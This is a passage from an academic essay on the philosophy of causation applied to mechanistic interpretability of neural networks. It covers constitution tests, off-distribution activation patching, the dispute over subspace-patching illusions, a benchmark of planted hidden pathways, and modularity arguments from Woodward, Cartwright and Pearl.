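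The exemption also does not solve the cholesterol problem. In *Downward Causation and Levels*, Woodward requires a higher-level cause to have the same effect, or nearly the same, whichever lower-level state realises it. A gas at a given temperature exerts almost exactly the same pressure for nearly all arrangements of its molecules, so temperature qualifies. In the table, both plural values make the model prefer "are", so number has a definite effect on the choice of verb, but not on the logit difference, which is 2 in one case and 6 in the other. When the condition holds, Woodward claims only that nothing is lost by explaining the effect with the higher-level variable, not that this is better than explaining it with molecules or coordinates.

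### Heads as parts of a performance

We can also ask whether a head causes a network's performance of a task or is part of it. Philosophers of neuroscience distinguish causation from *constitution*, which relates the activity of a whole to the activities of its parts. When a rat's hippocampus forms a map of a maze, the firing of certain neurons is part of the mapping rather than a separate, earlier event that causes it.

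Carl Craver's *Explaining the Brain* (2007) offers a test for constitution called *mutual manipulability*. A part's activity belongs to the mechanism if experimenters can change the activity of the whole by intervening on the part, and also change the part's activity by intervening on the whole (Baumgartner and Casini, 2025, *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*). Blood flow in the brain rises during many mental tasks, but people can still perform the tasks if something prevents the rise. Blood flow therefore fails half of the test, and Craver concludes that it is not a component.

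A head passes the test if ablating it makes the model choose the wrong verbs and the head becomes more active when the model reads sentences in which a verb must agree with its subject. However, some variables that are related only by causation also pass. Woodward mentions the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane, which affects how the ion channels in the membrane open, while the channels also affect the voltage. Experiments that clamp the voltage show that it causes the channels' behaviour, yet the pair satisfies mutual manipulability. Language models contain similar loops when they write several words in a row. A head influences the next word, and the model then reads that word back in, which influences the same head at the next position, but the word is not made up of heads.

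Romero (2015), in *Why there isn't inter-level causation in mechanisms*, points out a conflict between Craver's test, Woodward's theory and the common view that wholes and their parts cannot cause each other. If both halves of the test used Woodward's interventions, Woodward's theory would imply that the part causes the whole and the whole causes the part. Romero resolves the conflict by treating the experiments on wholes as fat-handed, so that they change the whole and the part together without either causing the other.

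In 2016 Baumgartner and Alexander Gebharter argued that any experiment that changes the activity of a whole must also change some component by a separate path. Baumgartner, Casini and Krickel (2020) give the reasoning in *Horizontal Surgicality and Mechanistic Constitution*. The whole's activity cannot change unless some component changes at the same time, and simultaneous changes cannot cause each other. Switching a model to sentences that need verb agreement is an example, because it triggers the network's performance only by triggering its components.

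Woodward's exemption does not solve this problem. It covers changes in the variables that the target supervenes on, so an experimenter has to know which variables those are to apply it. A researcher who has defined grammatical number in terms of a particular coordinate knows this, but a researcher studying verb agreement runs the experiment to find out which heads the performance supervenes on.

Without any restrictions on fat-handed experiments, components that contribute nothing to a behaviour would count as parts of it. Baumgartner and colleagues describe an amplifier in which a transistor's heat sink warms up whenever the amplifier works. A change in the input voltage affects both the amplification and the warming, but the sink contributes nothing to the amplification. In a network, the sink would correspond to a head that responds to every plural subject and writes a vector that no later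 component reads.

Their solution is the *horizontally surgical* intervention. Such an intervention may change both the whole and a part, but the two changes must be simultaneous, and it may directly change at most one part at each lower level. They prove that if such an intervention changes both the whole and a part, the part is a component. Suppose the part were not a component. Since the whole changed, some real component at the part's level must have changed at the same moment. Because the part and this component changed simultaneously, neither change caused the other. The intervention therefore directly changed two parts at one level, which the definition rules out.

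Patching seems well suited to this test, since overwriting one head's output affects other heads only through the changed output. But that output contains hundreds of numbers, and if these count as parts at a lower level, the patch directly changes many of them at once. Timing is a more serious problem. If "performing the task" means producing the right verb, the performance changes after the head does, which violates the simultaneity requirement. If it means the whole run in detail, patching any head changes the performance at the moment of the overwrite, so every head counts as a component.

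### Between the prompt and the verb

Craver, Stuart Glennan and Mark Povich proposed a replacement for mutual manipulability in 2021 that suits networks better. They describe a phenomenon as a process with a starting condition and an end condition, and count as components the activities that lie causally between the two. Three experiments and a matching condition are together enough to identify one. Each has a counterpart in patching:

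| Evidence that a part is a component | Counterpart for a head |
|---|---|
| Starting the process while inhibiting the part changes the end condition | Ablating or noising the head on a clean prompt changes the verb |
| Stimulating the part produces the end condition | Patching the head's clean output into a corrupted run restores the verb |
| When the process runs normally, the part is active | The head is active on the clean prompt |
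| The activity is of the same kind and in an overlapping range in all three experiments | The patched values resemble the ones the head produces by itself |

Baumgartner and Casini object that this makes constitution a kind of causation, whereas Craver originally aimed to describe a different relation. Finding the components becomes just a matter of working out the causal structure between input and output. They also object that the new test cannot show that something is not a component. Craver and colleagues accept that some components fail it. Either of a person's kidneys can regulate the concentration of the blood on its own, so removing one has no effect. The bottom bracket of a bicycle holds the axle of the pedals, but stimulating it cannot make the bicycle move. An attention head that writes the same vector on every prompt might be similar to the bracket. Patching its output between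 prompts would do nothing, even if the model made mistakes without it.

The loss of a separate relation matters less to someone who patches a head than to a philosopher who wants constitutive explanations to be a distinct kind, because it shows how to describe the patching result. The head's output and the final logits are distinct variables that a researcher could overwrite in any combination, and the model computes the head's output first. A patch that changes the verb therefore shows that the head's output causes the verb. If the other experiments also succeed, the head is a component of the process that leads from the prompt to the verb. It would be misleading to add that the head causes the network to perform the task, because the performance is not a further event that the head sets off.

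### Whether these are mechanistic explanations

Identifying one component does not fully explain how the network does the task. In *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (explainable AI), Rabiza says that a mechanistic explanation divides a system into parts and operations, works out which part performs which operation, and, where possible, puts them back together in a working model. Rabiza thinks interpretability research can do this and gives the example of curve detectors, neurons that respond to curved lines, which Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI studied in 2021 in the image-recognition network InceptionV1. The researchers sorted the neurons in the first five convolutional layers into families and traced the connections between them. In their account, detectors for simple striped patterns feed into detectors for rough lines, which combine into lines and early curves, and these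 form the curve detectors. They also set out to build the inferred algorithm into a new network from scratch. A successful rebuild would be strong evidence for their account, because it would show that the parts as described are enough to do the job.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi include mechanism in their definition of the field. They say mechanistic interpretability seeks causal, falsifiable explanations of the network itself, in terms of what is really inside it. They count an explanation as faithful only if its intermediate steps closely match the network's activations layer by layer, so predicting the right final answers is not enough. They admit that the project depends on the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, their conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms that networks learn when they generalise.

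In *Does Mechanistic Interpretability Research Provide Mechanistic Explanations?*, a 2026 conference talk, Stein argues that the central examples of mechanistic interpretability are not mechanistic explanations. Philosophers have argued that some complex systems cannot be understood mechanistically because they resist decomposition, and neural networks seem to have this kind of structure. Either networks can be decomposed after all, or interpretability does not explain them mechanistically. Stein argues that the empirical evidence counts against the first option and uses case studies to support the second.

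The dispute depends on what counts as a part. If the parts have to be neurons, plenty of evidence supports Stein's view, since many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. But a network that can't be divided into parts one way may be divisible in another. In the invented adding network, for example, the neurons mix two quantities that a rotation separates. Stein's conclusion would follow if no such change of coordinates worked for real networks, but showing that is harder than showing that neurons are the wrong parts. Rabiza's example for the opposing view comes from the early layers of an image model, and success there is weak evidence about how a language model picks a verb.

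Researchers can use patching whichever view is correct. To show that a head's output causes the verb, they need to change that one variable properly and see whether the verb changes. They don't need to divide the rest of the network into parts with separate jobs.

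## Activation values the network never produces by itself

A change can meet every condition for an intervention and still set its target to a value it never takes in ordinary operation. Suppose an engineer wants to know what turns the ventilation fan in a factory, and raises the boiler pressure to three times its usual maximum. A safety valve opens, and the escaping steam turns the fan. The pressure did cause the fan to turn, but in ordinary operation an electric motor turns it and the boiler plays no part.

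A patch can mislead in the same way. Writing an unusual vector into a network satisfies I1 to I4 exactly as writing a usual one does, because none of the conditions requires that X ever take this value by itself. It may be true that if the head's output were this vector, the model would answer "Paris", but it doesn't follow that the head's output is why the model answers "Paris" to questions about France. On Woodward's notion of invariance, a relation between X and Y can hold in one range of X and differ in another. An *off-distribution* activation, one that the network does not produce on any ordinary input, tests the network outside the range in which its usual mechanism works.

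### Mixing natural values

Steering at high strength can push activations outside the range the network produces by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, mention experiments that multiplied a feature's value by up to 15. They show with a simple geometric argument that patching can also leave this range, even though it copies only values that the network produced on some real prompt.

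Suppose a layer has two neurons whose natural activations, for some class of inputs, fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Let the source activation be (1, 0) and the base activation (0, 1), both on the edge of the disc. Copying the first neuron's value from source to base gives (1, 1), which lies √2 ≈ 1.41 from the centre. Both values occurred in real runs, but they never occur together for these inputs. For any source u and base v, the patched point is (u₁, v₂), which lies outside the disc whenever u₁² + v₂² > 1.

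The proof shows only that some patches leave the disc. If both points are drawn uniformly at random from the disc, about one patch in ten lands outside it.

Grant and colleagues also work out which shapes of the natural region guarantee that no patch can leave it. Any values that the neurons take separately must also be possible together, because a researcher could patch them in one neuron at a time. Among convex shapes, those without dents or holes, only a box with its sides parallel to the neuron axes has this property. In such a box, each neuron can take any value in its range, whatever the others do. Neurons in a real layer respond to the same text and tend to vary together, so their activations are unlikely to fill a box.

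Patching a head's whole output avoids the problem at the head but not downstream. After the France/Germany patch, the residual stream contains one head's vector from the France run and the other heads' vectors from the Germany run. Their sum may be one that no ordinary prompt produces.

Grant and colleagues measured such departures for three methods: adding the difference between two average activations, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of them, and running a variant of distributed alignment search, which trains a direction to swap. They tested the first two on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and the third on a 7-billion-parameter model. For each method, they compared patched vectors with natural ones using the earth mover's distance, which is roughly the average distance the points of one cloud would have to move to turn it into the other. This distance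 was larger for all three methods than between two sets of natural vectors. The researchers stress that this doesn't invalidate the methods, because a departure may have no consequences.

### When a departure matters

Whether it matters depends on what the rest of the network does with it. Suppose the next step multiplies the activation h by a matrix W. If the patch adds a vector v with Wv = 0, then

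W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh

and the next step receives exactly what it would have received anyway. The set of such vectors is the *null space* of W, and it can be large. In GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter language model from OpenAI, each MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions have no effect on anything later.

Departures outside the null space can also be harmless. Suppose later layers use only the sign of some quantity b, and b tends to be larger when another quantity a is larger. Copying b from a prompt where a and b are both low into a prompt where both are high creates a pair of values that never occurs naturally. If b has the same sign in both prompts, the output stays the same.

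The dangerous departures, which Grant and colleagues call pernicious, are those that set off a *hidden pathway*, a computation that ordinary inputs never trigger. They construct an example with four activations and three units:

n₁ = max(0, 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
n₂ = max(0, h₂ − 0.5)
n₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)
score = n₁ + n₂ + n₃

The circuit assigns an input to class A if the score is above zero. Each class has two natural activation vectors. To turn B into A, a researcher adds the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to each B vector.

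| Activation vector | n₁ | n₂ | n₃ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A2: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B1: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B2: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B1 patched: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B2 patched: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches make the circuit answer A. Patched B2 produces this answer through n₁, which A1 also uses. Patched B1 produces it through n₃, which is inactive on all four natural vectors, so its success is no evidence about how the circuit recognises A. Each patched vector lies about 0.87 from its nearest natural neighbour, so distance from natural activations doesn't distinguish them.

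The effect of a hidden pathway may also appear only in some contexts. In an extension of the example, the circuit has a third class, C, and receives an extra number from elsewhere. With the patch, the circuit outputs A when that number is below 0.75 and C when it is above. Without the patch, the number would have to exceed at least 1 to produce C. An experimenter who tested only low values would conclude that the patch simply changes the answer from B to A. Ruling out every such effect would require testing every context, which nobody can do.

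Grant and colleagues argue that whether such an activation is harmful depends on the claim being made. If the claim is only that adding a given vector makes the circuit answer A, a hidden pathway does not undermine it. Conversely, a change in the null space of a matrix does not affect the product, but it can alter the individual terms of the multiplication and so mislead someone making claims about those terms.

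### The dispute over subspace patches

The first detailed case came from Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, who studied patches that swap a single direction and leave the rest of the vector alone. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input. It turns x into three hidden values (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The output ignores h₁. The value h₂ is always 0, but would matter if it changed, and the researchers call such a direction *dormant*. Only h₃ carries the input. Here is what happens when a researcher runs the network on 1 and copies various things from a run on 5:

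| Copied from the run on 5 | Hidden values | Output |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| h₁ and h₂ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| the component along (1, 1, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Copying h₁ and h₂ in full has no effect on the output, but copying only their component along the direction halfway between them works as well as copying h₃. The value of h₁ differs by 4 between the two runs, and copying along the halfway direction adds half of this difference to both h₁ and h₂. The output counts h₂ double, so it changes by 4. Unlike the parasite features described earlier, the halfway direction works by changing h₂, which the network never changes by itself.

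Makelov and colleagues then found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. Given a prompt such as "Mary and John went shopping, and John handed some milk to", the model should answer "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues had earlier found heads in layers 7 and 8 that write a signal for which name position to avoid, and heads in later layers that read this signal and copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 sits between these two groups of heads and seemed to contribute almost nothing. Makelov and colleagues still used distributed alignment search to look for a direction in that MLP that would make the model prefer the wrong name when patched from a prompt with the two names in the opposite order. They measured what percentage of the logit difference between the right and wrong names each patch removed. On average, the model no longer prefers the right name at 100%, and it prefers the wrong one above that.

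| Patch | Logit difference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its null-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the part that the name-copying heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The MLP direction owes most of its effect to a part that cannot affect the output by itself. Patching the entire MLP slightly strengthens the right answer. The residual-stream direction keeps nearly all its effect after the equivalent test. The researchers tested on sentences with new names, objects, places and wording, so overfitting doesn't explain the MLP result. What the layer had learned can't explain it either, because they could find a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random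 numbers.

They expect such directions to be common. Whenever two components communicate through the residual stream, the signal also enters every MLP in between. Each MLP's activations then probably contain one direction in the null space that tracks the signal and another that could reproduce the signal in the output, and a trained search can combine the two. They report the same pattern for facts in the larger GPT-2 XL, where patching a single direction can make the model output that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. They also show that such patches are nearly equivalent to a popular way of editing a fact by changing a layer's weights. This would explain why edits succeed even in layers that don't seem to store the fact.

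Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), the inventors of distributed alignment search, object to the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* and argue that the null-space test would reject good explanations too. In the copying network, the genuine direction h₃, or (0, 0, 1), splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which the output ignores, and (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with the second vector alone gives 1.8 instead of 5, only 20% of the effect.

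Makelov and colleagues scale the remaining vector to length one before patching, which changes that figure to 5, so h₃ passes. (A footnote in the reply mistakenly states that scaling would make the loss larger.) But the misleading direction also passes, because the output depends on only one combination of the hidden values and both directions overlap with it. The copying network is therefore too small to show whether the test works. The objection's general point still holds. Natural activations vary both inside and outside the null space, so a direction that tracks a real signal in an MLP will usually have a null-space part, and losing some effect when that part is removed doesn't prove that the direction is spurious.

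Wu and colleagues also think the evidence from real models is weak. They count a patch that flips 4.2% of answers, in a model that gets 91.6% right, as a failure to find anything, since they often see patches that flip about 85%. The logit measure can make the effect of such a patch look substantial. If the model's probability for the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the patch has removed about half of the logit difference without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection and argued that several components usually share a signal, so a component whose patch reliably removes half of the difference is important. Wu and colleagues' criticism of the Eiffel Tower experiment is harder to answer. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the search only had to find some direction that makes the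 model return one particular answer.

Both groups agree on where the information is. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they got 70% accuracy in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP. Atticus Geiger, a co-author of their reply, also co-authored the published version of the original paper (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024). The groups disagree about what a successful patch through an otherwise unused route reveals. Wu and colleagues would treat it as a discovery about the network's latent causal structure, and Makelov and colleagues as a false lead about how the network does the task. Both can be right, since the first claim is about what the network would do and the second is about what it does. But neither group could check how often false leads occur, because nobody knew the true mechanism behind each successful patch.

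### Planting hidden pathways

In September 2026, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, found a way to know it. They added hidden pathways to four pretrained models: GPT-2 small, two Pythia models with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. The main tasks were verb agreement ("The keys near the cabinet" should continue with "are") and gendered pronouns ("The king from Paris said that" should continue with "he"). Each planted unit computes

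a = max(0, u·x − b)

where x is the input to some later MLP, u is a fixed direction, and the threshold b lies just above the largest value of u·x on any test prompt. The unit is therefore silent on all of these prompts, and the model's answers stay the same. If a patch pushes x far enough along u, the unit switches on and pushes the answer one way or the other.

The researchers built four kinds of pathway. Three visibly drive some unit outside its natural range, by adding new units, pushing one existing neuron, or pushing 64 neurons together. The fourth spreads the push over 128 neurons and caps each at the edge of its natural range, so only the combination of values is unnatural.

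The experiments comprised 1,405,500 interventions in 928 configurations, including full patches, average differences added at strengths of up to 5, and several versions of distributed alignment search. Any intervention could be rerun with the planted pathways switched off. If a patch had produced the intended answer and the answer flipped back in the rerun, the patch had succeeded by the wrong mechanism.

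Distance from natural activations, the most obvious warning sign, did not reliably identify these cases. Liu and Chen scored it by the probability that a wrong-mechanism success lies further from natural activations than a genuine success does, so 0.5 is chance. On the pronoun task, two common distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46 in all four models, so the wrong-mechanism successes tended to lie closer to natural activations than the genuine ones. On the agreement task, neither measure scored above 0.62. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, typical-looking change can alter the answer through a planted pathway, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger change. Hidden pathways that arise naturally may not behave the same way, but the result refutes the assumption that a patch is trustworthy because it stays close to natural activations.

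### Clamping what comes after the patch

Their alternative looks at the computation after the patch. It works in four steps:

1. Run the model on ordinary prompts and record the range of every later MLP neuron at the last position, separately for each answer. The range leaves out the most extreme 0.1% of values at each end.
2. Run the patched model and note its answer and its logit difference, LD.
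3. Run the patched model again, but force every later neuron back into the range it has on ordinary prompts with that same answer. Call the new logit difference LD_clamped.
4. Divide the loss by the typical size of the logit difference on ordinary prompts.

For a positive LD, the score is

(LD − LD_clamped) / median |LD|, or 0 if this is negative.

For instance, if the patch gives a logit difference of 4, clamping reduces it to 1, and the typical value is 3, the score is (4 − 1) / 3 = 1. A departure in the null space changes no later neuron, so it scores 0. In the three-unit circuit above, n₃ is always 0 on natural A inputs. Clamping n₃ to 0 removes the whole effect of patching B1 but does not change the effect of patching B2, because n₁ stays within its range under that patch. So the test distinguishes these two patches, which distance could not do.

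The table gives the lowest and highest average scores across the four models and two tasks. A score of 0.5 again means guessing. For comparison, Liu and Chen ran a test that Grant and colleagues had proposed. It adds the unnatural part of a patched vector to ordinary runs and checks whether the output changes.

| Test | Pathways that drive units out of range | Pathways that keep every neuron in range |
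|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest natural activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Adding the unnatural part to ordinary runs | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
| Clamping later neurons | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Clamping after moving activity towards natural patterns | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Clamping works well when the pathway shows up in individual neurons, because that is the activity it is meant to detect, so Liu and Chen treat these results as a sanity check. When every neuron stays in range, clamping has little to remove. It scored at most 0.70 on the three larger models, and reached 0.94 only on GPT-2's agreement task. The last row shows a partial repair, which first moves each later layer's activity towards the patterns of its 30 most similar natural examples. It scored 0.73 to 0.85 on both Pythia models and on Qwen's agreement task. On the pronoun task it scored only 0.57 for GPT-2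 and 0.48 for Qwen, and no test they tried worked reliably for Qwen on that task.

The test also ignores attention heads and other token positions, so it would miss a hidden pathway there. The figures are less stable than their two decimal places suggest. When the researchers reran one GPT-2 configuration on a different graphics processor, the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 to 66.

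### How often it happens

The benchmark supports the warning about trained directions. When Liu and Chen trained distributed alignment search on models with planted pathways that drive units out of range, 81–100% of its successes on the pronoun task depended mainly on those pathways. On the agreement task, where the natural signal is strong, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but 47–76% in Qwen. They also ran a search that had to avoid the main directions of variation and the direction that the ordinary search finds. It still succeeded on 8–26% of examples in the pronoun task, and planted pathways produced 76–100% of these successes. High accuracy under patching is therefore not evidence about a model's own mechanism if a search can find an easier route.

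These figures apply when such a route exists, so the researchers also tested the original models with nothing planted. They counted the successes in which clamping removed more than one typical logit difference. With full patches, average differences and ordinary distributed alignment search, the share was at most 0.8% in every model and task. Even the restricted search produced no such cases among its 2,232 successes in Pythia-6.9B when it had to avoid only the ordinary search's direction and one main direction of variation. This fits the view of Wu and colleagues that a real signal spreads over many directions, so a search barred from the main ones can still find part of it.

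Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. On the agreement task, about 30% of the restricted search's successes depended on out-of-range activity: 49 of 154 when the search had to avoid one main direction, and 47 of 155 when it had to avoid four. On pronouns, the counts were 10 of 71 and 8 of 69. All of these cases came from patches at the last token in layer 20, where full patches produced none. The neurons involved are active in normal use but went beyond their usual range. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates, because without a planted pathway nobody can switch the suspect route off, and later layers may react to the clamping itself.

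In models with planted pathways, the same count detected 80–94% of the wrong-mechanism successes that drive units out of range, but at most 2.6% of those that keep every neuron in range. The zeros for ordinary patching are therefore good evidence that it rarely relies on out-of-range successes of this sort, but they provide almost no test of whether it relies on in-range ones.

### Keeping patches in the natural range

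The easiest precaution is to choose prompts well. Researchers often corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to the vectors of its key tokens. Zhang and Nanda compared this with swapping the key tokens for similar ones, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". In GPT-2 XL, the apparent contribution of the early-middle MLP layers to factual recall peaked two to five times higher with noise than with swapping. In some arithmetic tasks, though, swapping gave the sharper peaks. In the task with Mary and John, a head that helps the model spot the repeated name looked harmful under noise, apparently because the noise disrupted the head's usual behaviour. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping, but do not claim that results from noise are illusory. Swapping requires matched pairs of prompts with the same number of tokens, which are hard to write for some questions.

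Replacement values can also come from other real inputs. Causal scrubbing does this throughout a network, replacing activations that should not matter under a given hypothesis with values from other inputs. Liu and Chen describe it as a way to stay within the natural distribution, while Grant and colleagues list it among methods that deliberately leave it. Both can be right, because each value is natural but a combination of values from different inputs may not be. Patching the whole residual stream at one position reduces this mixing, because everything the model has computed at that position so far passes through it. Makelov and colleagues recommend patching there, though the intervention is less specific because the stream also carries the model's other information at that position.

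Another option is to project the patched vector onto the region between natural examples. In the three-unit circuit, this removes the hidden pathway. Patched B1 becomes (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), midway between A1 and A2, and n₃ is inactive. But the score is then 0, so the circuit doesn't classify the midpoint of two A vectors as A. An average of natural activations can be a vector the network never produces.

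Grant and colleagues build the pull into the training of the direction. They add a penalty for the distance between the patched vector and the average of natural vectors that have the intended values:

total loss = ε × (distance from that average) + (error in the patched output)

In the 7-billion-parameter model, small values of ε reduced the departure from natural activations without lowering accuracy. In a small artificial task, training a variant on the penalty alone cut the departure from 0.032 to 0.007, and the resulting directions worked better on new classes. The method needs natural examples for every combination of values, so the researchers had to generate extra prompts for the larger model. It also penalises both harmless and harmful departures, so a small departure does not guarantee that hidden pathways stayed inactive.

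Liu and Chen applied their penalty to the later layers instead, and tested it only on GPT-2. On the pronoun task without the penalty, at least 98.5% of successes relied on planted pathways that drove units out of range. The penalty cut that share to under 5% and lowered the success rate from 94–98% to 87–89%, a small drop when the search can find the model's own mechanism. With the restricted search, the penalty reduced the number of successes, but 92–100% of the remaining ones still relied on the pathways.

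All these remedies make it harder to separate things that always occur together. If a model's activations for France and for the French language never vary independently in ordinary text, a researcher can only find out which one drives an answer by patching in a combination the network has never produced. An example is France with German. A strong penalty would push that patch back towards a pair that ordinary text produces and leave the question unanswered. It would be better to allow the unnatural combination and then clamp the later neurons, to check whether the answer still depends on activity that ordinary prompts produce.

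## Modularity, and networks that make up for a missing part

Patching, like clamping the later neurons after a patch, assumes that a researcher can override some parts of a network while the rest keep working by the same rules. Philosophers call this assumption *modularity*.

*Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition* (Hausman and Woodward 1999) applies modularity to systems of equations in which each equation gives one variable in terms of its direct causes. Such a system is modular if an intervention on any variable can replace that variable's own equation and leave the others true.

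Interventionists want modularity because it separates equations that describe mechanisms from equations that merely fit the data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two systems of equations that agree on every observation. With invented numbers and no unmeasured influences, the first system is Y = 2X and Z = X + 3Y. Substituting for Y gives the second, Y = 2X and Z = 7X. When X = 1, both give Y = 2 and Z = 7. If someone sets Y to 0 while X stays at 1, Z falls to 1. Z = X + 3Y still holds, but Z = 7X fails, although nobody intervened on Z. The second system is therefore not modular, and it misdescribes what causes Z.

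Hausman and Woodward also use modularity to defend the causal Markov condition, on which many methods of inferring causes from observational data depend. Roughly, they argue that once a variable's direct causes are fixed, any remaining variation in it works like a small intervention. If X doesn't cause Y, the remaining variation in X shouldn't be correlated with Y. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright objected, and Hausman and Woodward (2004), in *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition*, conceded some gaps and restated the argument. Cartwright (2006), in *From metaphysics to method*, still considered the proof invalid. So did Steel (2006), in *Comment on Hausman & Woodward on the causal Markov condition*, who thought that a reformulated version could work but would probably add little insight. Patching doesn't depend on how this dispute is resolved, because researchers can intervene on a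 network directly instead of inferring its arrows from correlations.

### Toasters and carburettors

Cartwright's broader objection is that many causal systems are not modular. *Modularity* (Cartwright 2001) describes a toaster in which heat expands a sensor until it closes a circuit. An electromagnet then releases a lever, which moves the toast rack and breaks the circuit. A bolt joins the rack to the lever, so in a working toaster nothing can move the rack independently of the lever. Yet the lever clearly causes the rack to move. If all causal systems were modular, it would also be impossible to build a bomb that nobody can defuse, and Cartwright sees no good reason to believe that such a bomb is impossible.

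Daniel Hausman defends modularity by arguing that two effects rarely share all their causes. In a toaster, for example, the rack's movement depends on the bolt, but the break in the circuit does not. Cartwright answers that the bolt is part of what makes the machine this kind of toaster, not one of the causes at work inside it. She adds that without the bolt, no law would connect the lever to the rack.

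Cartwright's *Causation* gives the carburettor as another example. Separate equations describe how airflow determines the amount of petrol in the chamber, how air pressure determines the airflow, how petrol leaves a tube, and how the pistons lower the pressure. The geometry of the chamber affects the parameters of all these equations. Engineers design it this way because a separate mechanism for each connection would waste space and materials. As a result, nobody can change one equation without redesigning the chamber, which changes the others.

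Pearl (2007), in *Hunting Causes with Cartwright*, replies that an intervention only has to override an equation, not change its parameters. Two falling objects obey a₁ = g and a₂ = g, and nobody can change g for just one of them. But someone can catch the first object, which makes a₁ = 0 while the second keeps accelerating at g. Similarly, a flow regulator on the carburettor's tube would fix the flow of petrol without altering the chamber. Pearl adds that an intervention can be useful in calculations even when nobody can perform it. Governments can't simply stop people from smoking, but they can restrict advertising, which can help researchers estimate the effect of smoking on cancer.

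Cartwright could answer that a carburettor with a regulator is a different machine, just as a toaster without its bolt is. But the old machine's other laws still hold in the new one, which is all an experimenter needs to draw conclusions about them. This doesn't show that every causal system is modular, and Woodward, in *Mechanistic Explanation*, grants that many biological systems plausibly need a less machine-like kind of explanation.

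Cartwright also points out that experimenters can sometimes use a manipulation that affects more than one variable, as long as they know how much it changes the outcome by other routes. The comparison of two coffee vectors used a similar idea to separate coffee from breakfast.

A transformer's weights resemble the carburettor's geometry. An attention head applies the same weights at every token position, so the equations for its output at positions 5 and 9 share all their parameters. Editing the weights to change one equation also changes the other. Patching works like the flow regulator, because it overrides the head's output at position 5 without changing the weights. A network also has no counterpart to the bolt, because code can overwrite any stored value separately, although the resulting combination of values may be one that no ordinary input produces.

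### What "modular" can mean in a network

The word "modular" has other uses, and a network can be modular in one sense but not in another. As long as the weights stay fixed, every network is modular in Hausman and Woodward's sense. For example, the two neurons in the invented adding network store the partial sum S and the number c in mixed form. Overwriting n₁ changes the output, but the rule output = −0.2n₁ + 1.4n₂ is still true.

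People also call a system modular if separate parts perform separate functions. The adding network isn't modular in this sense, because neither neuron is responsible for S. In *What Is a Mechanism?* (2002), Woodward requires that it be possible in principle to change the behaviour of one part of a mechanism independently of the others. He used this requirement to criticise psychologists' diagrams that divide the mind into boxes. He says such diagrams are "rarely accompanied by convincing evidence" that the parts corresponding to the boxes are modular (quoted in *Woodward on mechanisms*, a 2011 post on the blog Understanding Society). A diagram that assigns roles to attention heads needs such evidence too. This evidence can be easier to get for a network than for a mind, because a researcher can change one head and measure all the others.

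In a third sense, a system is modular if each concept can change while the others stay the same. This holds for S and c in the adding network after a rotation separates them. It fails when a model reads more concepts than its activations can vary independently, as in the example of coffee, breakfast and evening.

| What "modular" means | Is it true of networks? | Conclusion that requires it |
|---|---|---|
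| Overwriting one activation leaves the other equations unchanged | Yes, if the weights are fixed | Replacing this head's output makes the model answer "Paris" |
| Separate parts perform separate functions | Sometimes | This head handles countries and nothing else |
| Each concept can change independently of the others | It depends on the concepts and on how the network stores them | The country makes the model answer "Paris", and the language does not |

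Patching itself needs only the property in the first row. The other properties matter when someone assigns the head a function or attributes the effect to a concept.

### A part with a backup

Modular equations do not guarantee that removing an important part will have a visible effect. Let M be a main part, B a backup and Y an output, each of which is either on (1) or off (0). The backup switches on when the main part is off, and the output is on if either part is on:

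B = 1 − M
Y = 1 if M = 1 or B = 1, and otherwise 0

Suppose M is normally on. A researcher can then switch the parts off one at a time or together:

| Switched off | M | B | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| M | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| M and B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

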